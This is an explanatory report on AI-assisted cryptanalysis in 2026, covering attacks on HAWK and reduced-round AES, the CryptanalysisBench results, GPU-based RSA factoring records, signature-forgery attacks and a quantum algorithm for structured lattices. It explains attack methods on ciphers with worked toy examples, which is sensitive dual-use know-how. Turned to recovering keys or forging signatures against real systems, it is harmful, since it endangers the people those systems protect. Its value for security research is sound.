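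The attack on HAWK doesn't carry over to the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out that the attack exploits the polynomial structure HAWK added to the lattice isomorphism problem and doesn't affect the general problem.

Another attack on HAWK appeared at almost the same time. The consultant who had argued in 2025 that AI could not break modern encryption describes it in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). An anonymous preprint dated 17 July reduced the problem for HAWK-512 to 385 dimensions, a weaker result than Anthropic's reduction to 257. The cryptographer Hengyi Luo then identified himself on NIST's public forum as the preprint's author and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK*, by Mureau and Pellet-Mary, confirms that Luo announced the attack there but doesn't mention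 GPT-5.6. The paper, dated 30 July, also presents a third attack, which likewise needs 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 but whose first stage works for a wider class of lattices. All three attacks lead to lattices of nearly the same shape, and Mureau and Pellet-Mary suspect that they have more in common than is yet known.

### Seven rounds of AES

In each round, AES replaces every byte of the data using a fixed table called the S-box, mixes the bytes and adds material derived from the key. Cryptanalysts routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. They also assume a powerful attacker who can choose any messages and see them encrypted under the unknown key.

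The best attack on seven-round AES was a meet-in-the-middle attack from 2013. The attacker first calculates the sequences of values that could appear halfway through the cipher and stores them in a huge table. She then takes real encrypted messages, guesses part of the key, and works inwards to calculate the sequence at the halfway point. If that sequence is in the table, her guess is probably right. For one of the bytes involved, she has to try all 256 possible values and look up each result.

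Mythos removed the need for this guess by storing a fingerprint of each sequence that is the same for all 256 values. As a simpler example, suppose an unknown number has been added to every entry in the list 5, 9, 12, and the attacker sees 8, 12, 15. The differences between neighbours are 4 and 3 in both lists, so she can look up the differences without knowing what was added. The change in AES is more complicated because it involves the S-box, and Mythos called its fingerprint for this case the Möbius Bridge.

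Each fingerprint initially took about half a million table lookups to calculate, which was more time than it saved. Mythos found shortcuts that cut this to about 400 lookups. Altogether, the running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how it is measured, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

It also needs 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under a single key. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion messages per second, would take about 1.3 million years to produce them. Cryptographers often rate an attack by the largest of its time, data and memory requirements, and by that measure the faster version is no improvement, because it needs as much data as before. The researchers therefore also describe a version that balances the three. It needs 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*.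 That is about six times better, which is a fairer measure of progress than the figure of 200 to 800.

Mythos needed more prompting on AES than on HAWK. In the first runs it gave up, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Mythos then rewrote its agents' instructions to make them look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, which told it to look for harder results and not to switch to another cipher. At the end of that period, it found the Möbius Bridge. By the time it had refined the attack, it had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments). The cost was again about $100,000.

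### A week to find, a month to check

Mythos found the AES attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month and several hundred hours becoming confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the field as they went, so specialists might have been quicker.

The HAWK attack was far easier to check than the attack on seven-round AES, because anyone can generate a HAWK-256 key, run the program and see whether the recovered key signs messages. The AES attack can't be tested this way. Anthropic's program recovers complete keys only for a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, it measures individual steps and calculates the total from them. A mistake in that calculation, or in an assumption behind it, would not show up as a failed attack.

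Human experts also make such mistakes. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) claimed to recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, which would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's attack. Their algorithm relied on four unproven assumptions about numbers, and they later conceded a mistake. AI makes the problem worse because it can produce plausible claims much faster than experts can read them. On the NIST forum, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed that anyone presenting an AI-assisted attack should supply either a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller version. Daniel Apon, who had confirmed the HAWK result within hours, asked for a common procedure for judging such claims.

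Some of Anthropic's later results pass Saarinen's test. One is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a standardised cipher for small devices. The best published attack on that many rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, and Anthropic had not yet worked out which keys are harder to recover.

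### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026), by researchers from several universities and Anthropic, used this kind of automatic check to compare models. Each of its 191 tasks is based on a real encryption, signature or hashing scheme (hashing condenses data into a short fingerprint). Most of the schemes were losing entries in NIST's competitions. The first tier contains 49 schemes for which practical attacks had already been published. The second tier contains the other 142. Only a few of these had a published practical attack, so the models faced them both at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains the hardest targets, including seven-round AES.

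In each task, a model can read the scheme's source code and send permitted requests to a second computer that holds the secret key. It has to write a program that recovers the key, forges a message or wins some other standard security game. The testers then run the program again with new keys. If the game is to tell two cases apart, guessing would be right half the time, so the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. A scheme counts as broken if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts. The table below shows the share of schemes broken, as published in July 2026.

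| Model | First tier | Second tier, easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

Mythos 5 is an updated version of the model that attacked HAWK and AES. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work.

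The models may have scored high in the first tier partly because they had read about the attacks in training. To test this, the team included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme for which researchers had published an efficient attack only in May 2026. Four of six models found some attack on it, but none reproduced the stronger published attack.

The last column overstates the models' success against the designs themselves. Together the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, ten by exploiting programming errors in the reference software and two by exploiting gaps in the specification. Only the other two, SpoC and KINDI, had real design flaws, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before.

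SpoC encrypts messages on small devices. It loads the key into an internal state and scrambles that state with a reversible function. In one version, the designers left out the first scrambling step when the message is empty. An attacker who obtains one encrypted empty message and one encrypted single-block message can reconstruct the whole state, reverse the function and recover the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack separately. KINDI's designers left out a standard check on incoming messages because they had a proof that the scheme was safe without it. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong and recovered the secret key.

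The models failed more often at carrying out an attack than at finding one. None broke SIKE within the time limit, although a working attack has been public since 2022. The models often named the right method but then started a general-purpose search program that never finished.

### Known tools, applied more thoroughly

Almost everything in the HAWK attack already existed. Van Gent and Pulles had shown how much a symmetry would help an attacker, Ducas had supplied the search algorithm, and replacing ζ with −ζ is elementary number theory. NIST had asked for more study of HAWK's problem in exactly this setting, though it said earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to it. Mythos tried a combination that the experts had missed. Part of Ducas's proof fails for the new lattice, so Straznickas and Weis had to replace that part with some new mathematics.

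If AI's main strength is applying known tools more thoroughly, it should be most effective against schemes that people have studied least thoroughly. The AES and HAWK results fit this. Cryptographers have attacked AES since the late 1990s, and the model improved on their work by a small factor. HAWK dates from 2022, and the model cut its exponent by about 40% at the smallest size and by more than a quarter at the others. Two cases can't establish the rule, especially since public-key schemes like HAWK need more mathematical structure than AES, which gives attackers more to exploit. The results on SpoC and LEA, which have also had much less scrutiny than AES, fit the pattern too.

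In *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, a consultant accepts that he was wrong to think AI wouldn't affect the mathematics of encryption. He still holds that a network can't learn to decrypt AES from examples, and these results don't contradict that. He worries most about ciphers that outsiders have hardly examined, such as manufacturers' own designs in industrial equipment, national algorithms and encryption built into small devices. Each result cost about $100,000 and took a week of computing, plus the cost of checking. At that price, many more people could afford to look for flaws in these ciphers, and not all would publish what they found. RSA has been examined far more, since mathematicians were studying how to factor large numbers long before anyone used them for encryption.

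## Factoring records and the attacks on 1024-bit RSA in 2026

The best published method for factoring large RSA numbers is the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. In September 2026, two engineers used it to factor the largest RSA challenge numbers yet, with software that AI systems had helped them write. In November, Google DeepMind reported new attacks on 1024-bit RSA, a key size that most systems have abandoned.

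### Factoring with squares

If an attacker can write n as x² − y², she has two factors, because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). For n = 3233, the number from the first RSA example, the first square above n is 57² = 3249. Subtracting 3233 leaves 16, which is 4², so the factors are 57 − 4 = 53 and 57 + 4 = 61.

This was quick only because 53 and 61 are close together. With n = 2041, an attacker who starts at 46² and works upwards has to go as far as 85², her fortieth attempt, before the difference is a square. With a properly made RSA key, she would never get there. But she can combine several failed attempts:

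| x | x² − 2041 | Prime factors | Primes appearing an odd number of times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 3 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 2, 3, 7 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 2, 5 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 5, 7 |

Each prime in the last column occurs there twice, so every prime appears an even number of times in the product 75 × 168 × 360 × 560, which is the square 50,400². Modulo 2041, 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 is 311 and 50,400 is 1416. The squares of 311 and 1416 leave the same remainder, so 2041 divides 1416² − 311² = (1416 − 311)(1416 + 311) = 1105 × 1727. Euclid's algorithm shows that 1105 and 2041 share the factor 13, and the other factor of 2041 is 157. Sometimes both primes divide the same bracket, and she has to try another combination.

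The quadratic sieve, which set the records until the mid-1990s, works this way. Its name comes from how it searches for suitable values of x. The values for which a given prime divides x² − n occur at regular intervals, so a computer can mark them off without doing any divisions.

### The number field sieve

The quadratic sieve has to factor numbers about half as long as n into small primes. For a 270-digit n, these numbers have about 135 digits, and very few numbers of that size have only small prime factors. The number field sieve uses pairs of much smaller numbers instead. It has four main steps.

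The attacker first chooses a polynomial that equals n at some whole number m. For n = 3233, she could choose x³ + 2x² + 6x + 13, which equals 3233 at m = 14. She then defines a number field, an extended number system with a new symbol α for which α³ + 2α² + 6α + 13 = 0. If she replaces α with 14, any calculation in the new system becomes an ordinary calculation modulo 3233, because the polynomial then equals 3233, which is zero modulo 3233.

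Occasionally this step alone reveals the key. For example, 2041 equals 12³ + 2 × 12² + 2 × 12 + 1, and the polynomial x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1 factors into (x + 1)(x² + x + 1). Substituting x = 12 gives the factors 13 and 157. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes real keys of a special form that are vulnerable to a version of this trick. The trick practically never works when the primes are chosen randomly.

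In the second step, sieving, the attacker searches for pairs of whole numbers a and b that produce two numbers with only small prime factors. In the example, these two numbers are a − 14b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 13b³. The pair a = −1, b = 1 gives −15 = −3 × 5 and 8 = 2³, so the attacker keeps it. Such a pair is called a relation. Computers can search different ranges independently, so thousands of machines can easily share the work.

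Next, the attacker looks for a set of relations whose product is a square in both number systems. As in the table above, she only needs to know which primes appear an odd number of times, but with millions of primes and relations, this becomes a huge linear system in which every entry is 0 or 1. In *CUDA-MPQS*, Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026) solved a system with about 16.7 million rows to factor a 155-digit number with the quadratic sieve. Solving the linear system is harder to split across machines than the sieving, because the machines have to keep exchanging intermediate results.

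In the last step, the attacker takes the square root in each system and replaces α with m. This gives her two numbers whose squares agree modulo n. She then applies Euclid's algorithm to n and the difference between the two numbers to look for a factor of n.

If one ignores smaller terms, the number of operations grows as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For RSA-2048, ln n is about 1,420 and ln ln n about 7.26, which gives e^81, or 2^116.9. For a 1,024-bit number the result is 2^86.8, and for an 896-bit number 2^81.9. RSA-2048 is therefore about 2^30 (a billion) times as hard as RSA-1024 and about 2^35 (34 billion) times as hard as an 896-bit number. The terms left out make the formula unreliable for absolute costs, but they matter less when one compares two sizes.

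### The two records of September 2026

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of numbers as a challenge to codebreakers. Researchers still use the list, partly because factoring records help them decide how long keys should be, as the computer scientist Nadia Heninger told SciTechDaily. She belonged to the team that factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, in February 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that this took about 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for a single processor core. The team used tens of thousands of machines over a few months. Sieving took 2,450 of the core-years, and solving the linear system took the other 250.

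On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260. He later explained that he had used the number field sieve and had developed the software with Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, or 13 years on a single graphics chip (GPU), and he estimated that it cost about $400,000. At first he had joked that he used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* guessed that he had tested primes at random, apparently without AI. There are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, too many for random testing to have worked.

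The record lasted 16 days. On 19 September, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with software he had made with Claude. Januszewski and Heinrichs report that the computation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days on up to 2,048 chips, which implies an average of about 1,100 chips in use.

The table compares the records with the cost formula. The chip times for the last two rows are extrapolations from RSA-896.

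| Number | Bits | Date factored | Cost formula | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | 2^63.9 | |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | 2^76.5 | |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2^79.1 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 2^80.5 | 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 2^81.9 | 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | not publicly | 2^86.8 | about 900 GPU-years |
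| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | not publicly | 2^116.9 | about a trillion GPU-years |

By Lu's cost estimate, 900 GPU-years would come to about $27 million. That figure is rough, and solving the linear system might make factoring a 1,024-bit number more expensive. In 2003, Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, and Eran Tromer estimated that a special-purpose machine could factor a 1,024-bit number in a year for a few dozen million dollars. Nobody has publicly built one. It now seems that a state or a large company could factor such a number for similar money with chips that anyone can rent.

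### What the AI did

Both engineers started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program for ordinary processors developed largely at the French institute Inria. Lu and Devin adapted it to run the sieving, the linear system, the square root and the first stage of the search for a polynomial on graphics chips. Ordinary processors still did the filtering, which removes duplicate and useless relations. Weis and Claude also adapted the program for graphics chips, but Weis hasn't disclosed how much of the time each step took.

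Sieving is hard to program for graphics chips because it makes small changes all over the computer's memory, which these chips handle badly. Other researchers had moved individual steps to graphics chips, but Januszewski and Heinrichs knew of no publicly available version of the whole number field sieve for them. They used AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to develop their own program, which runs the quadratic sieve. It has about 70,000 lines, and projects of this size used to need a team of specialists.

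The reported computing times make a new mathematical idea unlikely. Emmanuel Thomé of Inria, another member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. That is about 8,100 core-years on 2020 processors, so each of Lu's chips did the work of about 600 cores. Repeating the calculation for RSA-896 with the formula for computing effort also gives about 600. One would expect a gain of about that size from the chips' higher arithmetic speed. By the same formula, RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much computation as RSA-260, and the reported time was 2.2 times as long.

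AI therefore made it possible for individual engineers to run an old algorithm on new hardware. They still needed the hardware, and few people can use a thousand advanced chips for ten days. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, which covered the rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, also concluded that the 896-bit result had not produced a faster way to break modern encryption.

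Factoring times for 155-digit numbers show how much the choice of algorithm matters. Januszewski and Heinrichs factored RSA-155 with the quadratic sieve in 700.6 GPU-hours, or 29 GPU-days. They know of no larger number factored by that method. Lu reported about 1.2 GPU-days for a number of the same length with the number field sieve. Lu's newer chips explain only part of the 24-fold difference, and the number field sieve's advantage grows as numbers get longer.

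### Forging signatures without factoring

An attacker may not need to factor n if a device will apply the private key to numbers she chooses. In "textbook" RSA, the owner signs a number by raising it to the power d, the private key, modulo n. With the small key from the first RSA example, the signature for 2 is 1027 and the signature for 3 is 1857. An attacker who has both signatures can forge one for 6, without knowing d, by multiplying them modulo 3233. The result, 2902, is valid because 2902^17 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 3233.

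If she collects signatures for many small primes, she can sign any number she can express in terms of those primes. The same kind of sieving used for factoring can help her find such expressions. In textbook RSA, decryption is the same calculation as signing, so she can also decrypt messages this way.

In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria published an attack on textbook RSA that uses a device in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives these estimates:

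| Key length | Operations before | Operations with the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

The attacker also has to send billions of requests to the device that holds the key, and most online services would notice and block her. She has a better chance against a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and computes with them, if nobody monitors it closely. The researchers tested their attack on modules made by Thales. Textbook RSA is rare in website certificates, but some privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare use it.

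The reduction for 2,048-bit keys is large enough to worry the operators of such systems. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security level of RSA-260 at 74 bits, which would make RSA-896 about 75. If the operations in the table are comparable, an attack of 2^90 operations would need about 30,000 times as much computing as factoring RSA-896, or roughly a million GPU-years. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $30 billion. Hardly anyone would pay that for a single key, but factoring the key would cost about a million times more.

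### DeepMind's attack on padded signatures

Most systems prevent these forgeries by adding padding to a message before signing it. Suppose the owner of the small key signs only numbers from 3000 to 3099, so the first two digits are fixed and the last two carry the message. The product of two signatures is still a valid signature for some number, but that number falls in the permitted range only about 3% of the time. With hundreds of bits of padding, the number would almost never fall in the range by chance.

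An attacker can improve her chances of forgery by choosing messages whose padded values combine well. Coron, Naccache and Tibouchi (2010) described research on such combinations going back to the 1980s. By 2010, forgery was possible in polynomial time if the fixed padding took up about two thirds of the number and the attacker could choose the rest.

DeepMind's November 2026 work, also done with researchers from San Diego and Inria, applies when the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* ("Outdated encryption cracked in seconds") that DeepMind's AI agents had proved that padding then makes signatures no harder to forge. Since polynomial-time forgeries already existed for attackers who controlled only a third of the block, the new result presumably covers a more powerful kind of forgery,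 such as signing any number the attacker chooses.

According to the same article, the agents' algorithm improves on the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. The article also says that, in a test, the program used 3.5 times less processor time and less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key. The first two figures can't both describe the total work in the same comparison. The factor of 1,600 may refer to the padded case, where the older attacks were weaker, or to something other than processor time. If factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 900 GPU-years, the third figure means the attack would take less than one. Many organisations could afford that, but it is far more than the seconds claimed in the headline.

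The attack is unlikely to affect ordinary website certificates. A typical RSA signature on a certificate covers a 2,048-bit number that contains a 256-bit hash of the certificate. The rest of the number is fixed, so an attacker can influence only the hash, which is an eighth of it. She can't choose the hash freely either, because she would have to find a certificate that produces the one she wants. The attack matters more for systems that sign long pieces of data supplied by outsiders without hashing them first.

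DeepMind's attack may have built on the September attack by the San Diego and Inria researchers. The same institutions were involved in both, and iXBT says the agents confirmed their methods by repeating an RSA-1024 benchmark that had already been solved. If DeepMind's attack did build on the earlier one, people supplied the general approach and the agents improved it. That improvement would still be a larger mathematical contribution than the AI systems made to the factoring records, where they adapted existing software.

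### Factoring many keys together

DeepMind's second result concerns an attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length. In the number field sieve, she can use the same m for all of them, with a different polynomial for each, so the first number in every pair, a − bm, doesn't depend on the key. She can search once for the pairs in which this number is a product of small primes, store them, and reuse them for every key. For each key, she still has to check the second number and solve a separate linear system.

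iXBT reports that the agents reduced the average cost of each further 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier techniques. If this means compared with factoring each key separately, a further key would take about 30 GPU-years, as much as RSA-896 did. If it means compared with earlier methods for many keys, it would take less. The saving would mainly help an intelligence agency that had stored years of traffic protected by many different 1,024-bit keys. It does little for somebody who wants to read one person's messages.

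### The gap to RSA-2048

Better engineering will not make it practical to factor RSA-2048 with the number field sieve. At Lu's prices, the trillion GPU-years needed would cost about $30 quadrillion, a few hundred times the world's annual economic output. One graphics chip from 2026 does the work of about 600 processor cores from 2020. Engineers would need almost four more gains of that size to make RSA-2048 as easy to factor as RSA-896 is now. Even this understates the difficulty, because one of these chips costs far more than one processor core. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, it would take 70 years for factoring RSA-2048 to become as affordable as factoring RSA-896 is now.

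These calculations assume that attackers keep using the same algorithm on ordinary, non-quantum computers. A new algorithm could change the result at once, as the number field sieve did. The formula for the quadratic sieve, exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)), gives 2^146 operations for RSA-2048. The number field sieve cut this by a factor of nearly a billion, to 2^117.

In 2013, Thomé and three colleagues made a bigger improvement on a related problem. They found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithms in certain finite fields, for which the best methods a year earlier had been subexponential, like the number field sieve. Researchers have since solved a problem of this type with about 30,000 bits. Nobody has found a way to apply the idea to factoring, but a smaller improvement would be enough to threaten RSA. If somebody found a factoring algorithm whose formula had the powers 1/4 and 3/4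 in place of 1/3 and 2/3, with the same constant of 1.923, the formula would give 2^75 for RSA-2048, less than the current formula gives for RSA-260. The omitted terms could make the computation required much greater, but RSA-2048 would no longer be safe.

On 25 November 2026, Google published a 54-page paper by Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on its Gemini 4 model. The paper claims the first improvement since 1992 in the proven upper bound on the time needed to factor a number. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that people built Cogentic and wrote the first prompt, and that it produced the proof without further help. Google had not yet released the files others need to check the proof by computer.

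This result concerns what mathematicians can prove, not how fast anyone can factor. The cost formula for the number field sieve works well in practice but rests on unproven assumptions. The previous best proven limit, from 1992, matched the formula for the quadratic sieve. Cogentic's new limit has the same exponents as the formula for the number field sieve, 1/3 and 2/3, but a constant of 105 instead of 1.923. For RSA-2048, this gives about 2^6,400 operations, while trial division would need fewer than 2^1,024. The new limit is lower than the 1992 limit only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits.

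## The quantum algorithm for structured lattices, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, five days after Google published its new bound on factoring, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. According to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Like Google's bound, it is asymptotic. It matters because it exploits the algebraic structure that makes these standards efficient.

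### From a table of numbers to a few polynomials

In learning with errors, where b = As + e, a secret s with 512 entries requires a table A with at least 512 rows and 512 columns, or at least 262,144 random numbers. Structured lattices replace most of these numbers with copies of the rest.

A small example uses polynomials with four coefficients, with all numbers reduced modulo 17 and x⁴ = −1. If a = 2 + 7x + 5x² + 3x³, multiplying a by x moves each coefficient one place along and returns the last one to the front with its sign reversed, giving −3 + 2x + 7x² + 5x³. Multiplying a by any polynomial s is therefore the same as multiplying the coefficients of s by a matrix whose sixteen entries are all determined by the four coefficients of a. Its rows are (2, −3, −5, −7), (7, 2, −3, −5), (5, 7, 2, −3) and (3, 5, 7, 2).

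Ring-LWE is the version of learning with errors that uses single polynomials of this type. Module-LWE, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, has a small table of polynomials. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, A is a two-by-two table of polynomials with 256 coefficients each, so 1,024 numbers replace 262,144. The number of coefficients per polynomial, 256, is called the degree n, and the number of polynomials in the secret, here two, is the rank k.

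Structured lattices have short keys because one multiplication of polynomials produces 256 numbers, enough to hide 256 bits, while adding up rows of an unstructured table produces only one. Shrinking A doesn't shorten the keys, because a computer can generate even a large random table from a 32-byte seed. FrodoKEM, a scheme based on unstructured lattices, makes up for getting only one number per sum by using eight secrets at once. A key exchange with the middle version of FrodoKEM takes about 31,000 bytes. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 for a modern elliptic curve.

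The structure also gives the attacker a symmetry. Suppose the secret is s = 1 − x² + x³ and the errors are e = 1 − x². Then b = as + e = 1 + 5x − x² − 2x³. If she multiplies b by x, she gets 2 + x + 5x² − x³. The owner would have published this same result with the secret xs and the errors xe, which are just as small as s and e. Every short vector in the lattice therefore belongs to a family of 2n vectors of the same length, eight in this example and 512 in ML-KEM. In an unstructured lattice, a short vector usually gives her only one other vector of the same length, its negative.

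Ryan explains that the most practical attacks make almost no use of this symmetry and treat a structured lattice like an unstructured one of the same size. Cryptographers knew this might change. An EU research project warned in a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, that algebraic structure adds risk and that some special lattices had already proved easier to attack.

### Earlier quantum attacks on ideal lattices

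Among the special lattices, ideal lattices, which have rank one, have the longest record of quantum attacks. An ideal lattice consists of all the multiples of a single polynomial g, or all the sums of multiples of a few polynomials. In some early schemes, the private key was a short g and the public key was a description of its multiples. In 2014, cryptographers at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ described a quantum attack on one such scheme, Soliloquy, which they had designed.

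A quantum computer can find a polynomial h that has the same multiples as g, but h is usually very long. It equals g times a unit, which is a polynomial whose inverse is also in the ring. The attacker has to find this unit and divide it out.

Numbers of the form a + b√2 show how she does this. The number 1 + √2 is a unit, because (1 + √2)(√2 − 1) = 1. Suppose the secret is 5 + √2 and the quantum computer returns 45 + 32√2. Dividing repeatedly by 1 + √2 gives 19 + 13√2, then 7 + 6√2, then 5 + √2, then −3 + 4√2. She stops at 5 + √2 because the numbers shrink until that point and then start to grow. A ring of degree 256 has 127 independent units instead of one, too many for her to try every combination. However, taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions, and she can then find the right combination by rounding.

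In 2016, Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved that the rounding step works in the rings that matter here. That same year, Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding h. Later work extended the approach to ideal lattices without a short g, but the vectors it finds there are too long to break encryption.

None of this broke Ring-LWE. Each point of a Ring-LWE lattice consists of at least two polynomials, so the attacker has no single g to recover.

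### What the new algorithm solves

Anthropic's algorithm gets past this barrier because it works for module lattices of any fixed rank, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. If the rank stays fixed and only the degree n grows, this is quasi-polynomial. The best earlier attacks took exponential time, or very nearly.

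The result covers power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which are sets of polynomials where xⁿ = −1 and n is a power of two. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use such a ring with n = 256. FN-DSA, another signature scheme NIST has selected, uses n = 512 or 1,024.

CIRG attributes the speed-up to the algebraic structure but does not describe the algorithm's steps. The restriction to powers of two suggests that Anthropic's algorithm might work by repeatedly halving the ring's degree, though this is only a guess. In such a ring, the polynomials that contain only even powers of x form a smaller ring of the same type, with half as many coefficients. A degree of 256 can be halved eight times before it reaches 1. The attack on HAWK used the first of these halvings, since replacing ζ with −ζ leaves the even powers unchanged. An algorithm whose work was multiplied by a fixed power of n at every halving would take n^(O(log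 n)) steps, which is the growth rate that CIRG reports for fixed rank.

### Quantum states with a hidden shift

In the same months, other researchers found quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for related problems. They started from the dihedral coset problem, in which an attacker receives many quantum states that all hide the same number s. Each state is a superposition of two numbers, x and x + s, with a different random x each time. If she measures a state directly, she sees only one of the two numbers and learns nothing about s.

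A standard quantum operation, the Fourier transform, converts each state into a random label y, which she can read, and a quantum bit (qubit) with an angle proportional to y × s. Suppose all numbers are modulo 16. If the label is 8, the angle is half a turn when s is odd and zero when s is even, so she can measure the qubit to learn whether s is odd or even. Few labels are this useful, but she can combine two qubits into one whose label is either the sum or the difference of their labels. Combining 13 and 5, for example, gives 8 half the time. The best general method works like this and takes subexponential time. It does not speed up attacks on lattices, because a lattice problem in n dimensions becomes a problem with a hidden number of about n² bits.

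The problem is much easier if s is a list of small numbers and the modulus is a power of two. The labels are then lists too. Suppose the modulus is 4 and she has the labels (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 3). Adding them gives (4, 6), or (0, 2) modulo 4. Both entries are even, so she can learn from the combined qubit whether the second number in s is odd. Some additions will randomly turn into subtractions, but the entries stay even. If the lists have n entries, she can always find a suitable combination among n + 1 labels, using the same kind of linear algebra that finds squares in the number field sieve. Each doubling of the modulus adds another round and multiplies the number of labels she needs by about n. With a modulus close to n, she needs about log n rounds and so about n^(log n) labels.

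*Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) uses a related procedure to solve a variant of learning with errors in quasi-polynomial time when the modulus is a power of a fixed prime. In November, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) covered the case of moduli that are products of small primes. Neither result applies to ML-KEM, whose modulus is the prime 3,329. *Cyclotomic Cosets* also assumes the attacker receives quantum states, but a public key consists of ordinary numbers.

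This line of research is still relevant to ML-KEM. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) reports that Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng of Télécom Paris proved that Module-LWE is equivalent to a structured form of the dihedral coset problem. A fast quantum algorithm for either problem would give a fast algorithm for the other.

Mistakes are also easy to make in this area. In the summer of 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed a result that would have broken cryptography based on both structured and unstructured lattices. By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that no repair to the proof could make the algorithm work. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that the algorithm discards almost all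 of the information in the labels.

### The cost at the sizes in use

CIRG estimates that the algorithm would need at least 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. If every atom in the observable universe had been a quantum computer performing a billion operations per second since the Big Bang, together they would have performed about 2^354.

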